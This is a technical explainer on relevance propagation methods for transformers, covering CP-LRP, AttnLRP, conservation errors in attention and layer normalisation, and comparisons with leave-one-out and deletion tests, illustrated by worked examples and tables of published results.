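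Merging does better on other measures than on faithfulness. For ResNet-18, the share of relevance inside the annotators' box around the object rose from 0.65 to 0.69 under z+ and epsilon, and from 0.69 to 0.75 under alpha-beta. A map can improve on this measure simply by matching human expectations more closely, and the unchanged deletion scores are no evidence that it also describes the network better. The results were similar for a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. With a rule set designed for that network, merging left faithfulness almost unchanged, at 0.52 for simple questions and 0.45 to 0.46 for complex ones, but for complex questions the most relevant pixels fell more often on the objects needed for the answer.

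Pahde and colleagues also searched over settings of the gamma rule on VGG-13, a smaller VGG network with batch normalisation. They divided its layers into four groups, tried six values of $\gamma$ for each, and evaluated every combination with and without merging the normalisation, 2,592 configurations in all. The best $\gamma$ for faithfulness in the early convolutional layers depended strongly on whether they had merged the normalisation. So a rule set tuned on one version of a network may need retuning on the other, even though both give the same output for every image.

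## Why do attention and layer normalisation lose or inflate relevance?

Batch normalisation can be merged into a neighbouring layer because its constants are fixed after training. Attention and layer normalisation, both used in transformers, can't be merged this way because they compute their multipliers from each input. If the backward pass treats them like any other layer, attention can add relevance that wasn't in the output, and layer normalisation can cancel almost all the relevance it receives.

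### A product counts twice

Take $y = uv$, where both $u$ and $v$ depend on the input. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $u$ is $v$, and with respect to $v$ it is $u$, so Gradient × Input gives each a score of $uv$. With $u = 3$ and $v = 2$, the output is 6, but the scores add up to 12.

The scores in rule-based attribution are supposed to be shares of the output, but these two add up to 12 when the output is 6. Neither score is unreasonable by itself, since setting either factor to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, and leave-one-out therefore also gives 6 to each.

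There is a quick way to predict such totals. By the chain rule, the Gradient × Input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in the same proportion:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \left.\frac{d}{dt} f(t x)\right|_{t=1}.$$

In a ReLU network without biases, making the inputs 1% larger makes the output 1% larger, and the relevance scores add up to the output. If the output is instead a product of two inputs, the same change makes it about 2% larger, and the scores add up to twice the output.

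*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) showed that the standard way of propagating relevance conserves the total at an addition but generally not at a matrix multiplication. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the epsilon rule roughly doubles the total when it passes relevance to both factors of a matrix product. The same proof covers the z+ rule.

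In a transformer, the doubling is uneven because a skip connection runs around every attention block. Relevance that passes through three products in a row grows eightfold, while relevance that passes only through skip connections doesn't grow. The map can then overstate the relevance of whatever reached the output through attention. Halving every score would not correct this, because the scores are not all inflated by the same factor.

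### Inside an attention head

A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image) by a vector of numbers. An attention head computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average of token vectors. To find the weights, it multiplies the vectors by trained matrices, which gives a key for every token that goes into the average and a query for every token that receives one. The match score $q_{ij}$ compares the key of token $i$ with the query of token $j$, and softmax turns the scores into the weights:

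$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, x_i^\top W_K W_Q^\top x'_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{kj}}}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i.$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, $x$ is the set of tokens being averaged, and $x'$ is the set of tokens that supply the queries. In self-attention, $x$ and $x'$ are the same. A real head also multiplies each $x_i$ by a third matrix to obtain its value, but that matrix is constant, so one can treat it as a separate linear layer.

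Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived what Gradient × Input does to the total relevance in such a head:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The left side is the relevance that leaves the head at the bottom, and the right side is the relevance that arrived from above plus an error. The error depends on the covariance between match scores and token vectors, taken over the tokens with the attention weights as probabilities. It is rarely zero, since the head computes the scores from those same vectors.

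The scaling argument explains the factor of 2. If all the vectors grow by 1%, the average also grows by 1%, which accounts for the first term on the right. But each match score is a product of a key and a query, so it grows by 2%, and that shifts the attention weights. Ali and colleagues state the equation for centred scores and vectors, but this assumption isn't needed because both error terms in their more general version equal this covariance.

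A head with single numbers in place of vectors makes the error visible. Let the two tokens in the average be 2 and 1, and let the query be 1. The match scores are then 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 1.73. Treating the weights as constants gives a different map from Gradient × Input (the entries are rounded):

| | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
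| Gradient × Input | 1.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| Weights treated as constants | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.73 |

Gradient × Input returns 0.39 more than the head's output, or twice the covariance of 0.197. The excess is smaller when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token or when its match scores are all about equal, because the covariance is then near zero. The error can also be negative, depending on how the rest of the network uses the head's output. Ali and colleagues point out that some heads may therefore count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

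### Why layer normalisation cancels the total

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector by the mean and spread of its features:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents a division by zero and has nothing to do with the epsilon rule. A trained scale and shift usually follow, which we can leave aside because they are constant. For this operation, Ali and colleagues found that

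$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the relevance remains. Achtibat and colleagues give the loss for these values as 99%, which is too low.

The scaling argument explains this result too. Doubling every feature of the vector also doubles each feature's distance from the mean and the spread, so the output stays the same apart from the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$. If a function's output doesn't change when all its inputs are scaled by the same factor, its Gradient × Input scores add up to zero.

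The individual scores need not be small. Suppose a token's vector is (3, 3, 1, 1). Its mean is 2 and its spread is 1, so the normalised vector is (1, 1, −1, −1). If the relevance of the first output feature is its value of 1 and the other three have none, ignoring $\varepsilon$ gives:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
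| Spread treated as a constant | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

Gradient × Input correctly describes small changes here. Raising feature 1 increases its distance from the mean but also increases the spread, which offsets part of the gain. But Gradient × Input can't divide the output of 1 among the four features.

The cancellation is worse for text than the small table suggests. Researchers usually score a word by summing the scores of all the features in its vector, and layer normalisation works on each token separately. Directly below a normalisation layer, every word's total would therefore be close to zero, however much the word mattered. Further down, attention and skip connections mix the tokens again and the totals move away from zero, but the sum over all words is no longer closely related to the output.

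### Transformers under the old rules

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, were the first to apply LRP to attention, in a recurrent translation model that predates transformers. For a product of two numbers, they divided relevance in proportion to the factors' values, so that 3 × 2 = 6 gives 3.6 to the first factor and 2.4 to the second. This conserves the total, but the shares can change even when the product doesn't. Doubling the 3 and halving the 2 still gives 6, but the shares become about 5.1 and 0.9. Negative factors can also inflate the shares. With 3 and −2, the factors sum to 1, and the output of −6 is split into −18 and 12.

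Ding and colleagues' evidence comes from case studies of Chinese-to-English translation. In one, the system kept repeating the phrase "the history of", and the relevance scores pointed to an English word it had already produced as well as to the Chinese source. They concluded that faulty attention was only part of the cause. That is plausible, but they don't report changing the earlier words to see whether the repetition stopped.

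Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, then applied these rules to a transformer translation model to find out which attention heads matter. They traced relevance back only as far as the heads, not to the words. In each layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the rest. A separate pruning experiment removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word, were pruned last, and LRP had ranked many of those heads highly.

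This is decent evidence for the ranking of heads but provides little evidence about conservation, because Voita and colleagues normalised the scores within each layer. Any loss or gain that affected all the heads in a layer equally would not show up in the results.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) relies on conservation much more heavily. It uses LRP to measure what proportion of a translation decision comes from the source sentence and what proportion from the words already translated, and reports that models trained on more data depend more on the source. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the method applies the z+ rule to the products in attention, which counts them twice. Source words and earlier translated words reach the output through different attention blocks, so the double counting may not affect them equally.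 Comparing models of the same design is safer than relying on the proportions themselves, because the error is likely to be similar in each model.

Softmax causes a further problem because it gives a positive weight even to a token whose match score is zero. If a rule passes all of that weight's relevance back, the zero score receives some of it, and the next propagation step divides by zero or a number close to it. Achtibat and colleagues tested two such rules on Llama 2-7b, a language model from 2023, using a question about the height that Everest climbers reached in 1922. One rule passed relevance through softmax unchanged, and the other spread the unexplained part evenly over the inputs. Under both, the relevance scores exploded and the map looked like random noise. When no relevance went through softmax, the scores stayed between −4 and 4. This test used a single prompt, but they also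 left the older methods out of their main comparison because of instabilities in preliminary experiments.

### Chefer's normalisation

Chefer and colleagues tried to carry relevance through a whole transformer, including the skip connections. They noticed that relevance scores can become very large at an addition even though their total is conserved, as with the +10 and −9 in a residual block.

Their remedy is to rescale the two sides after each addition or matrix product. If the scores on the two sides have totals $S_u$ and $S_v$, the first side receives this share of the incoming relevance:

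$$\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}.$$

For a matrix product, the two totals are equal, so each factor gets half and relevance is no longer counted twice. For an addition, the rule limits the total relevance each path receives.

The rescaling doesn't limit the individual scores, however. Suppose the skip path carries the vector (10, −9) and the block carries (−9, 10). Their sum is (1, 1). If each entry of the sum has a relevance of 1, dividing that relevance in proportion gives (10, −9) to the skip path and (−9, 10) to the block. Each side's scores total 1, so the rescaling changes nothing and the large scores remain.

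The published maps also involve several steps beyond LRP. Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero, average over the heads and then multiply the resulting matrices together across all blocks. The last step comes from attention rollout, an earlier method that multiplies the plain attention matrices. The final map can't show evidence against a class, and its scores no longer add up to the output.

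They tested it on ViT-base, a vision transformer, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed pixels in two different orders, and the figures below are the areas under the accuracy curve for each order, in per cent.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with the z+ rule, down to the input | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Attention weights of the last block | 24.0 | 45.6 |
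| LRP stopped at the last attention block | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 |

In the first row, removing the pixels that plain LRP ranked most relevant had almost the same effect as removing those it ranked least relevant, so the ranking contained hardly any information about what the model used. LRP did far better when it stopped near the output, which suggests that errors build up as it propagates relevance back towards the input.

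It is less clear that the new propagation rule explains the result in the last row. Rollout, which uses no relevance scores, is only a few points behind. Achtibat and colleagues note that a follow-up by the same group dropped the LRP scores, kept the gradients and obtained more faithful maps in layers where one sequence attends to another.

### Detaching the multipliers

Ali and colleagues used a simpler method, which later papers call CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation. It runs the network normally, then treats the multipliers the network has computed as constants. Researchers had already used a similar method for the gates of LSTMs, an older recurrent design.

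In an attention head, this means fixing every weight $p_{ij}$ at its current value. The output $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$ is then an ordinary weighted sum, and the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\, p_{kj}}\, R(y_j).$$

In layer normalisation, they fix the factor $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$. Only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is linear and scales with the input. With $N$ features, and with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is

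$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_k x_k\,(\delta_{kj} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j).$$

The fixed factor cancels out of the fraction. This rule produced the second row of the feature table above, as the attention rule produced the second row for the small head.

Gradient × Input applies these fractions automatically once the attention weights and the normalisation factor are detached in the model's code. Detaching them also makes it faster, because the backward pass has less to compute. On a set of film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for ordinary Gradient × Input.

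Achtibat and colleagues later derived the rule of fixing the normalisation factor from deep Taylor decomposition, using the origin as the reference point and either dropping the constant part of the expansion or assigning it to the inputs. This gives the rule some theoretical support, but the same reference point also underlies the unstabilised rule, which produces noisy maps for deep image classifiers. The performance of the maps is a stronger argument for detaching the factor.

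### How much each rule helps

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on two models, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With both rules in place, the scores added up to nearly the model's output. Biases in the linear layers probably caused the small remaining differences. Under ordinary Gradient × Input, the totals were far off, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated with the output, so more confident predictions tended to have lower totals. Since detaching enforces conservation, the close match mainly confirms that these two operations were the main source of the error.

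The more demanding test is an insertion test on nine datasets, in which placeholders stand in for the words of a text until they are put back. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. They tried each rule separately, which makes it possible to see where the improvement comes from. Six of the nine datasets are shown here:

| Dataset | Random order | Gradient × Input | Attention rule only | Normalisation rule only | Both rules |
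|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | .673 | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | .664 | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
| Tweets, emotion | .516 | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | .640 | .772 | .797 | .829 | .838 |
| BACE (molecules) | .624 | .646 | .645 | .702 | .707 |
| MNIST (digits) | .324 | .942 | .942 | .947 | .948 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalisation rule, which alone raises the area by an average of 0.049 across all nine datasets. Adding the attention rule raises it by another 0.006. On SST-2 this second increase is only 0.001, which is too small to mean much without error margins, and on IMDB the attention rule alone makes the map worse. Ali and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all datasets, which is true of the two rules together but not of the attention rule alone.

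The attention rule matters more in a second test, which removes the words or atoms with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures the squared change in the model's output, so lower scores are better. On SST-2, Gradient × Input scored 2.10. The normalisation rule lowered this to 1.78, and adding the attention rule lowered it to 1.56. On the molecules, Gradient × Input scored 2.06, worse than the 1.95 for removing atoms in random order, and the two rules together lowered it to 1.61.

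The models were modest even for 2022. The two film-review classifiers were right 81.3% and 88.1% of the time, and the network for molecules and digits had two layers. But the benefit of detaching seems larger in bigger models. On Llama 2-7b, Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between the two deletion curves, which is about zero for a random order. Gradient × Input scored 0.18 and CP-LRP scored 7.85 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. For film reviews, they scored 0.12 and 1.72. Achtibat and colleagues' own method, AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the attention weights, scored higher than both.

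### What the fixed weights leave out

When the attention weights are detached, queries and keys receive no relevance. In self-attention, a word can still get a score through its value, which is part of the average. But the map leaves out the word's influence on which other words the head averages.

The head with tokens 2 and 1 shows the problem. Removing the second token gives the first one all the attention weight and raises the output from 1.73 to 2, so the second token was lowering the output by 0.27. It added 0.27, but it took 0.27 of the attention weight from a token whose value is twice as large. CP-LRP counts only what the token added and scores it +0.27, which is the right size but the wrong sign. Gradient × Input gives it 0.07, which is closer but still positive.

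CP-LRP also misses the query's effect. Setting the query to zero makes the two attention weights equal and lowers the output by 0.23, to 1.5. Gradient × Input gives the query a relevance of 0.20, while CP-LRP gives it zero. CP-LRP therefore conserves relevance in this head, but two of its three scores are further from the effect of removal than those of Gradient × Input. The tests suggest that this trade-off is usually worthwhile in a trained transformer, but they mostly measure gains from normalisation.

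The omission matters most when an explanation has to show why a model retrieved particular information. The words of a question may do little except direct attention to the right part of a passage, and CP-LRP would then assign most of the relevance to the passage and little to the question. Achtibat and colleagues add that one can't use CP-LRP to study the units that compute queries and keys, because their relevance is always zero.

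Holding the attention weights fixed also affects one of Ali and colleagues' own applications. They used CP-LRP to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained in this case to judge film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, although common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the judgement most strongly towards positive. They argue that the method avoids the confounding in a simple correlation between names and predictions because it separates a name's contribution from that of the words around it. But a name could also affect the result by changing how much attention other words receive, and with the weights fixed, that kind of bias would not appear in the name's score.

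## Do the rules written for transformers settle the matter?

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP (2024) to fill the gap CP-LRP leaves. It sends relevance back through the attention weights to the queries and keys, as well as through the values, and it scored higher than CP-LRP on every model in their tests. In later tests, which method scored higher depended on the model and the measure. AttnLRP's rule for products also makes the attribution map depend on the order in which the network multiplies the factors of a product.

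### How AttnLRP divides relevance

AttnLRP mostly works like CP-LRP. It uses the epsilon rule for linear layers and the identity rule for normalisation. Under the identity rule, every feature passes on exactly the relevance it received, which has the same effect as detaching the scaling factor. The two methods differ in how they treat products and softmax.

AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors. Setting any factor to zero makes the whole product zero, so there is no obvious reason to favour one of them. Achtibat and colleagues also derive the rule from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. The output of an attention head, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, is a sum of products. The rule first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum in proportion to their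 size, and then gives half of each term's share to the token:

$$R(x_i) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\, p_{kj}}\, R(y_j).$$

The other half goes to the attention weight $p_{ij}$, so nothing counts twice.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through softmax to reach the match scores. Let $x_i$ now stand for the scores that enter softmax and $s_i$ for the weights that come out. Raising $x_i$ raises $s_i$ at the rate $s_i(1 - s_i)$ and lowers every other weight $s_j$ at the rate $s_i s_j$. A first-order expansion at the actual scores combines these slopes into

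$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big).$$

With scores of (2, 0), for example, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The missing 0.76 goes to a bias term that the map leaves out. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by pointing out that softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. The two rules that made softmax conserve relevance were also the ones whose relevance values exploded on the Everest question.

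The attention head with tokens 2 and 1 and a query of 1 shows how the rules work together. Its output is 1.73. Half of that goes to the tokens through their values, and the other half to the attention weights. Softmax reduces the weights' half from 0.87 to 0.10, which the keys and the query share. The last row of the table gives the leave-one-out scores, found by removing each token from the average or setting the query to zero.

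| | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| CP-LRP | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

AttnLRP comes closer to leave-one-out than CP-LRP on all three scores, but it still has the wrong sign for the second token and gives the query very little relevance. The query's score is exactly a quarter of its Gradient × Input score, because the route from the output to the query crosses two products and AttnLRP halves the relevance at each. AttnLRP therefore only partly repairs CP-LRP's omission, since a word that matters because it directs attention gets some relevance, but a heavily reduced amount. The total of 0.96 also means that one can't check an AttnLRP map by comparing its sum with the output, because softmax may have absorbed a large and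 unknown amount of relevance.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* describes a simple way to compute AttnLRP using this halving. The method replaces each product $ab$ in the model's code with $\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \tfrac{1}{2}ab$, detaches the second term, and runs ordinary Gradient × Input. The output stays the same, but the gradient through the product is half as large. Softmax needs no change, because its rule is already Gradient × Input. This implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

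### A constant that changes the relevance but not the attention

Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so adding the same number to every match score leaves the attention weights unchanged. The relevance does change. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Achtibat and colleagues' paper. If we add 10 to both scores in the example above, they become (12, 10). The weights are still 0.88 and 0.12, but the rule now gives

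$$12 \times (1 - 0.88) = 1.43 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 \times (0 - 0.12) = -1.19,$$

using the unrounded weights. The map has changed from (0.24, 0) to (1.43, −1.19), though the sum is still 0.24. Masking a token out of the softmax altogether has the same effect with or without the constant. In the same units, removing the first token costs 1 and removing the second gains 0.14, so neither relevance map is close to the leave-one-out scores of (1, −0.14).

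Whether the change reaches the input tokens depends on where the constant comes from. If it comes from a bias in the layer that computes the keys, the epsilon rule assigns the additional relevance to that bias, and the tokens keep the same scores. But if the constant comes from a component shared by all the tokens' vectors, the tokens receive the additional relevance. With a query of 1 and keys of 12 and 10, the two tokens get 0.72 and −0.60 through their keys, although the shared component doesn't affect where the head attends. Reading the relevance of the keys or match scores directly, one of the uses Achtibat and colleagues recommend, reveals the change in either case.

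### The results of 2024

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with many other methods. They measured faithfulness by the area between two deletion curves on the image classifier ViT-B-16 (3,200 images) and on Llama 2-7b (4,000 texts). For two models that answer questions about a passage, they measured how often the token rated most relevant was part of the correct answer. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly useful for comparing types of layer. Higher scores are better in every column.

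| Method | ViT-B-16 | Llama 2-7b, film reviews | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM for attention | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
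| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time and records how the output changes. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from many altered copies of the image.

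On the image classifier, the rule for the attention weights hardly matters. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear and convolutional layers outside attention raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. Switching from that version to AttnLRP, which also uses the gamma rule, adds only 0.13. Two larger vision transformers gave similar results. In the same order, the three scores were 4.96, 6.97 and 7.17 for ViT-L-16, and 4.07, 5.99 and 6.06 for ViT-L-32. Most of the improvement therefore came from a rule that Montavon and colleagues described in 2019, before vision transformers existed. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing softmax in vision transformers when speed matters.

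The gamma rule also brings back the problem of tuning. Achtibat and colleagues chose γ by grid search, using 0.25 for the convolution and 0.05 for most linear layers, and they warn that other models may need other values. The language models didn't need the gamma rule because their maps had no visible noise. They suspect this has to do with text being made of discrete units, but they don't test the idea.

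AttnLRP has a clearer advantage on the language models. Achtibat and colleagues traced this advantage in another test by starting from CP-LRP and introducing the AttnLRP rules one type of layer at a time. Besides attention, Llama 2's feed-forward layers have gates that multiply two activations together. Mixtral has such gates and a router that sets how much each of several sub-networks contributes.

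| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | Llama 2-7b, film reviews | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gates and router | – | – | 0.96 |

Nearly half of the gain on Llama 2 comes from the gates, and more than half on Mixtral comes from gates and routing together. Flan-T5-XL, which has neither, improves only from 0.90 to 0.94. Ali and colleagues, who designed CP-LRP, had never written rules for gates or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it to them by treating one factor as a constant. The comparison on Mixtral is therefore partly with a version of CP-LRP that Ali and colleagues didn't propose, and this version did worse there than plain Gradient × Input.

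Rollout with gradients, a simplified method from Chefer and colleagues' group, is AttnLRP's best competitor on text and uses no relevance. It beats CP-LRP on Wikipedia and comes within about 10% of AttnLRP, which it matches on Flan-T5-XL. However, it produces a diffuse background of positive scores, which lowers the overlap between all the positive scores and the answer. On Mixtral, this overlap is 0.40 for rollout with gradients, 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.83 for AtMan, the best of the methods.

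The measure used for the question-answering models assumes that a good map highlights the answer in the passage. That seems fair for "In what country is Normandy located?", where the model presumably copies "France" from the passage. But the model also has to use the question to find the answer, and the measure would count a map as wrong if it gave the question most of the credit. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption isn't entirely accurate and use it to identify a trend.

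The AttnLRP paper also applies the method to units inside a model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", AttnLRP identified a unit in layer 17 of Phi-1.5, a small language model, as highly relevant to the answer "Arctic". Sentences about cold weather activated this unit most strongly. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another unit associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that both units affect the output, but strongly amplifying a unit would probably change the answer even if its relevance had been low. Both units are in feed-forward layers, where CP-LRP can also assign relevance, so the experiment doesn't test the new rules for attention.

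### One product, several maps

You et al. (2025) found that dividing a product's attribution equally between its factors is flawed because the shares depend on the order of multiplication. For example, $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ outputs 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, their product and $x_3$ each get 12, and the product's 12 is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 instead of 6.

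| How the network computes the product | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three factors in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row follows from Achtibat and colleagues' rule for products with more than two factors. All three maps are for the same function, and each map adds up to 24. Leave-one-out gives every factor a score of 24.

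Earlier work had shown that LRP depends on how ReLU layers and batch normalisation are arranged, and this example shows the same problem with multiplication. The problem matters less for an ordinary attention head, where softmax sits between the two products and fixes their order. Linear attention leaves out softmax to save computation, so a programmer can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the matrices of queries, keys and values.

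You et al. trained a one-layer network of this kind on small images of handwritten digits and computed its output in both orders, with the same weights. The two AttnLRP maps had an average correlation of 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other, both close to chance. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for the two orders, as its definition ensures, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't guarantee a useful map. The network was tiny and classified only about 85% of the digits correctly, so these correlations are poor evidence of how AttnLRP performs on a full transformer.

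### Leave-one-out and deletion tests disagree

For a more realistic comparison, You et al. used versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, trained to judge film reviews. The SST dataset consists of single sentences, and the IMDB dataset consists of whole reviews. For each map, they computed the correlation with the words' leave-one-out scores and the area between the two deletion curves.

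| Method | SST: correlation | SST: area | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on single sentences, but the two are practically equal on whole reviews. You et al. write in their introduction that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on insertion and deletion measures, but in their results it lags only on SST, by just 0.04, and is ahead on IMDB.

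The two measures assess different things. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful". Removing either word may change little, because the other still makes the verdict clear, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. But a map has to rank both words near the top to do well on a deletion test. Unlike the deletion curves, the correlation also depends on the sizes and signs of the scores.

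This difference is large in practice. On IMDB, ranking words by their leave-one-out scores gives an area of 3.14, less than half of what either version of LRP achieves. Long reviews usually contain many words that make the same point, so the effect of removing one word is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. You et al. also deleted IMDB reviews in blocks of 16 tokens to save time, which may add to the gap. The low correlations on IMDB are therefore weak evidence against either LRP method. Correlation with leave-one-out is more relevant for checking whether one particular word changed the verdict, while the deletion test is more relevant for finding all the evidence available to the model.

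You and colleagues then replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some layers and left the others alone. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out rises mainly when they change the later layers:

| Layers that use CP-LRP's treatment | SST: correlation | SST: area | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
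| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The correlation on SST supports this. But on IMDB, the highest correlation comes from changing the first seven to nine layers, and changing only the last two lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20. The deletion score on IMDB, though, improves mostly through changes to the later layers.

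The SST areas are also unstable. When all the other layers use CP-LRP's treatment, switching layer 1 between CP-LRP's treatment and AttnLRP's moves the area between 0.98 and 0.79. That change is almost five times the difference between plain AttnLRP and plain CP-LRP, so AttnLRP's narrow lead on this measure means little.

Softmax may not be the cause, either. You and colleagues have a plausible reason to suspect it, since a first-order expansion describes small changes in the match scores and removing a word changes them a lot. But CP-LRP also differs from AttnLRP in how much relevance it sends through the values. AttnLRP sends only half of a head's relevance through them, while the skip connection around the head passes on all the relevance it receives. CP-LRP sends the full amount, which changes the balance between attention and skip connections throughout the network. To separate the two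 possible causes, one could send the full amount through the values in some layers, or keep the halving and discard the half that goes to the attention weights.

### Finding the subject of a verb

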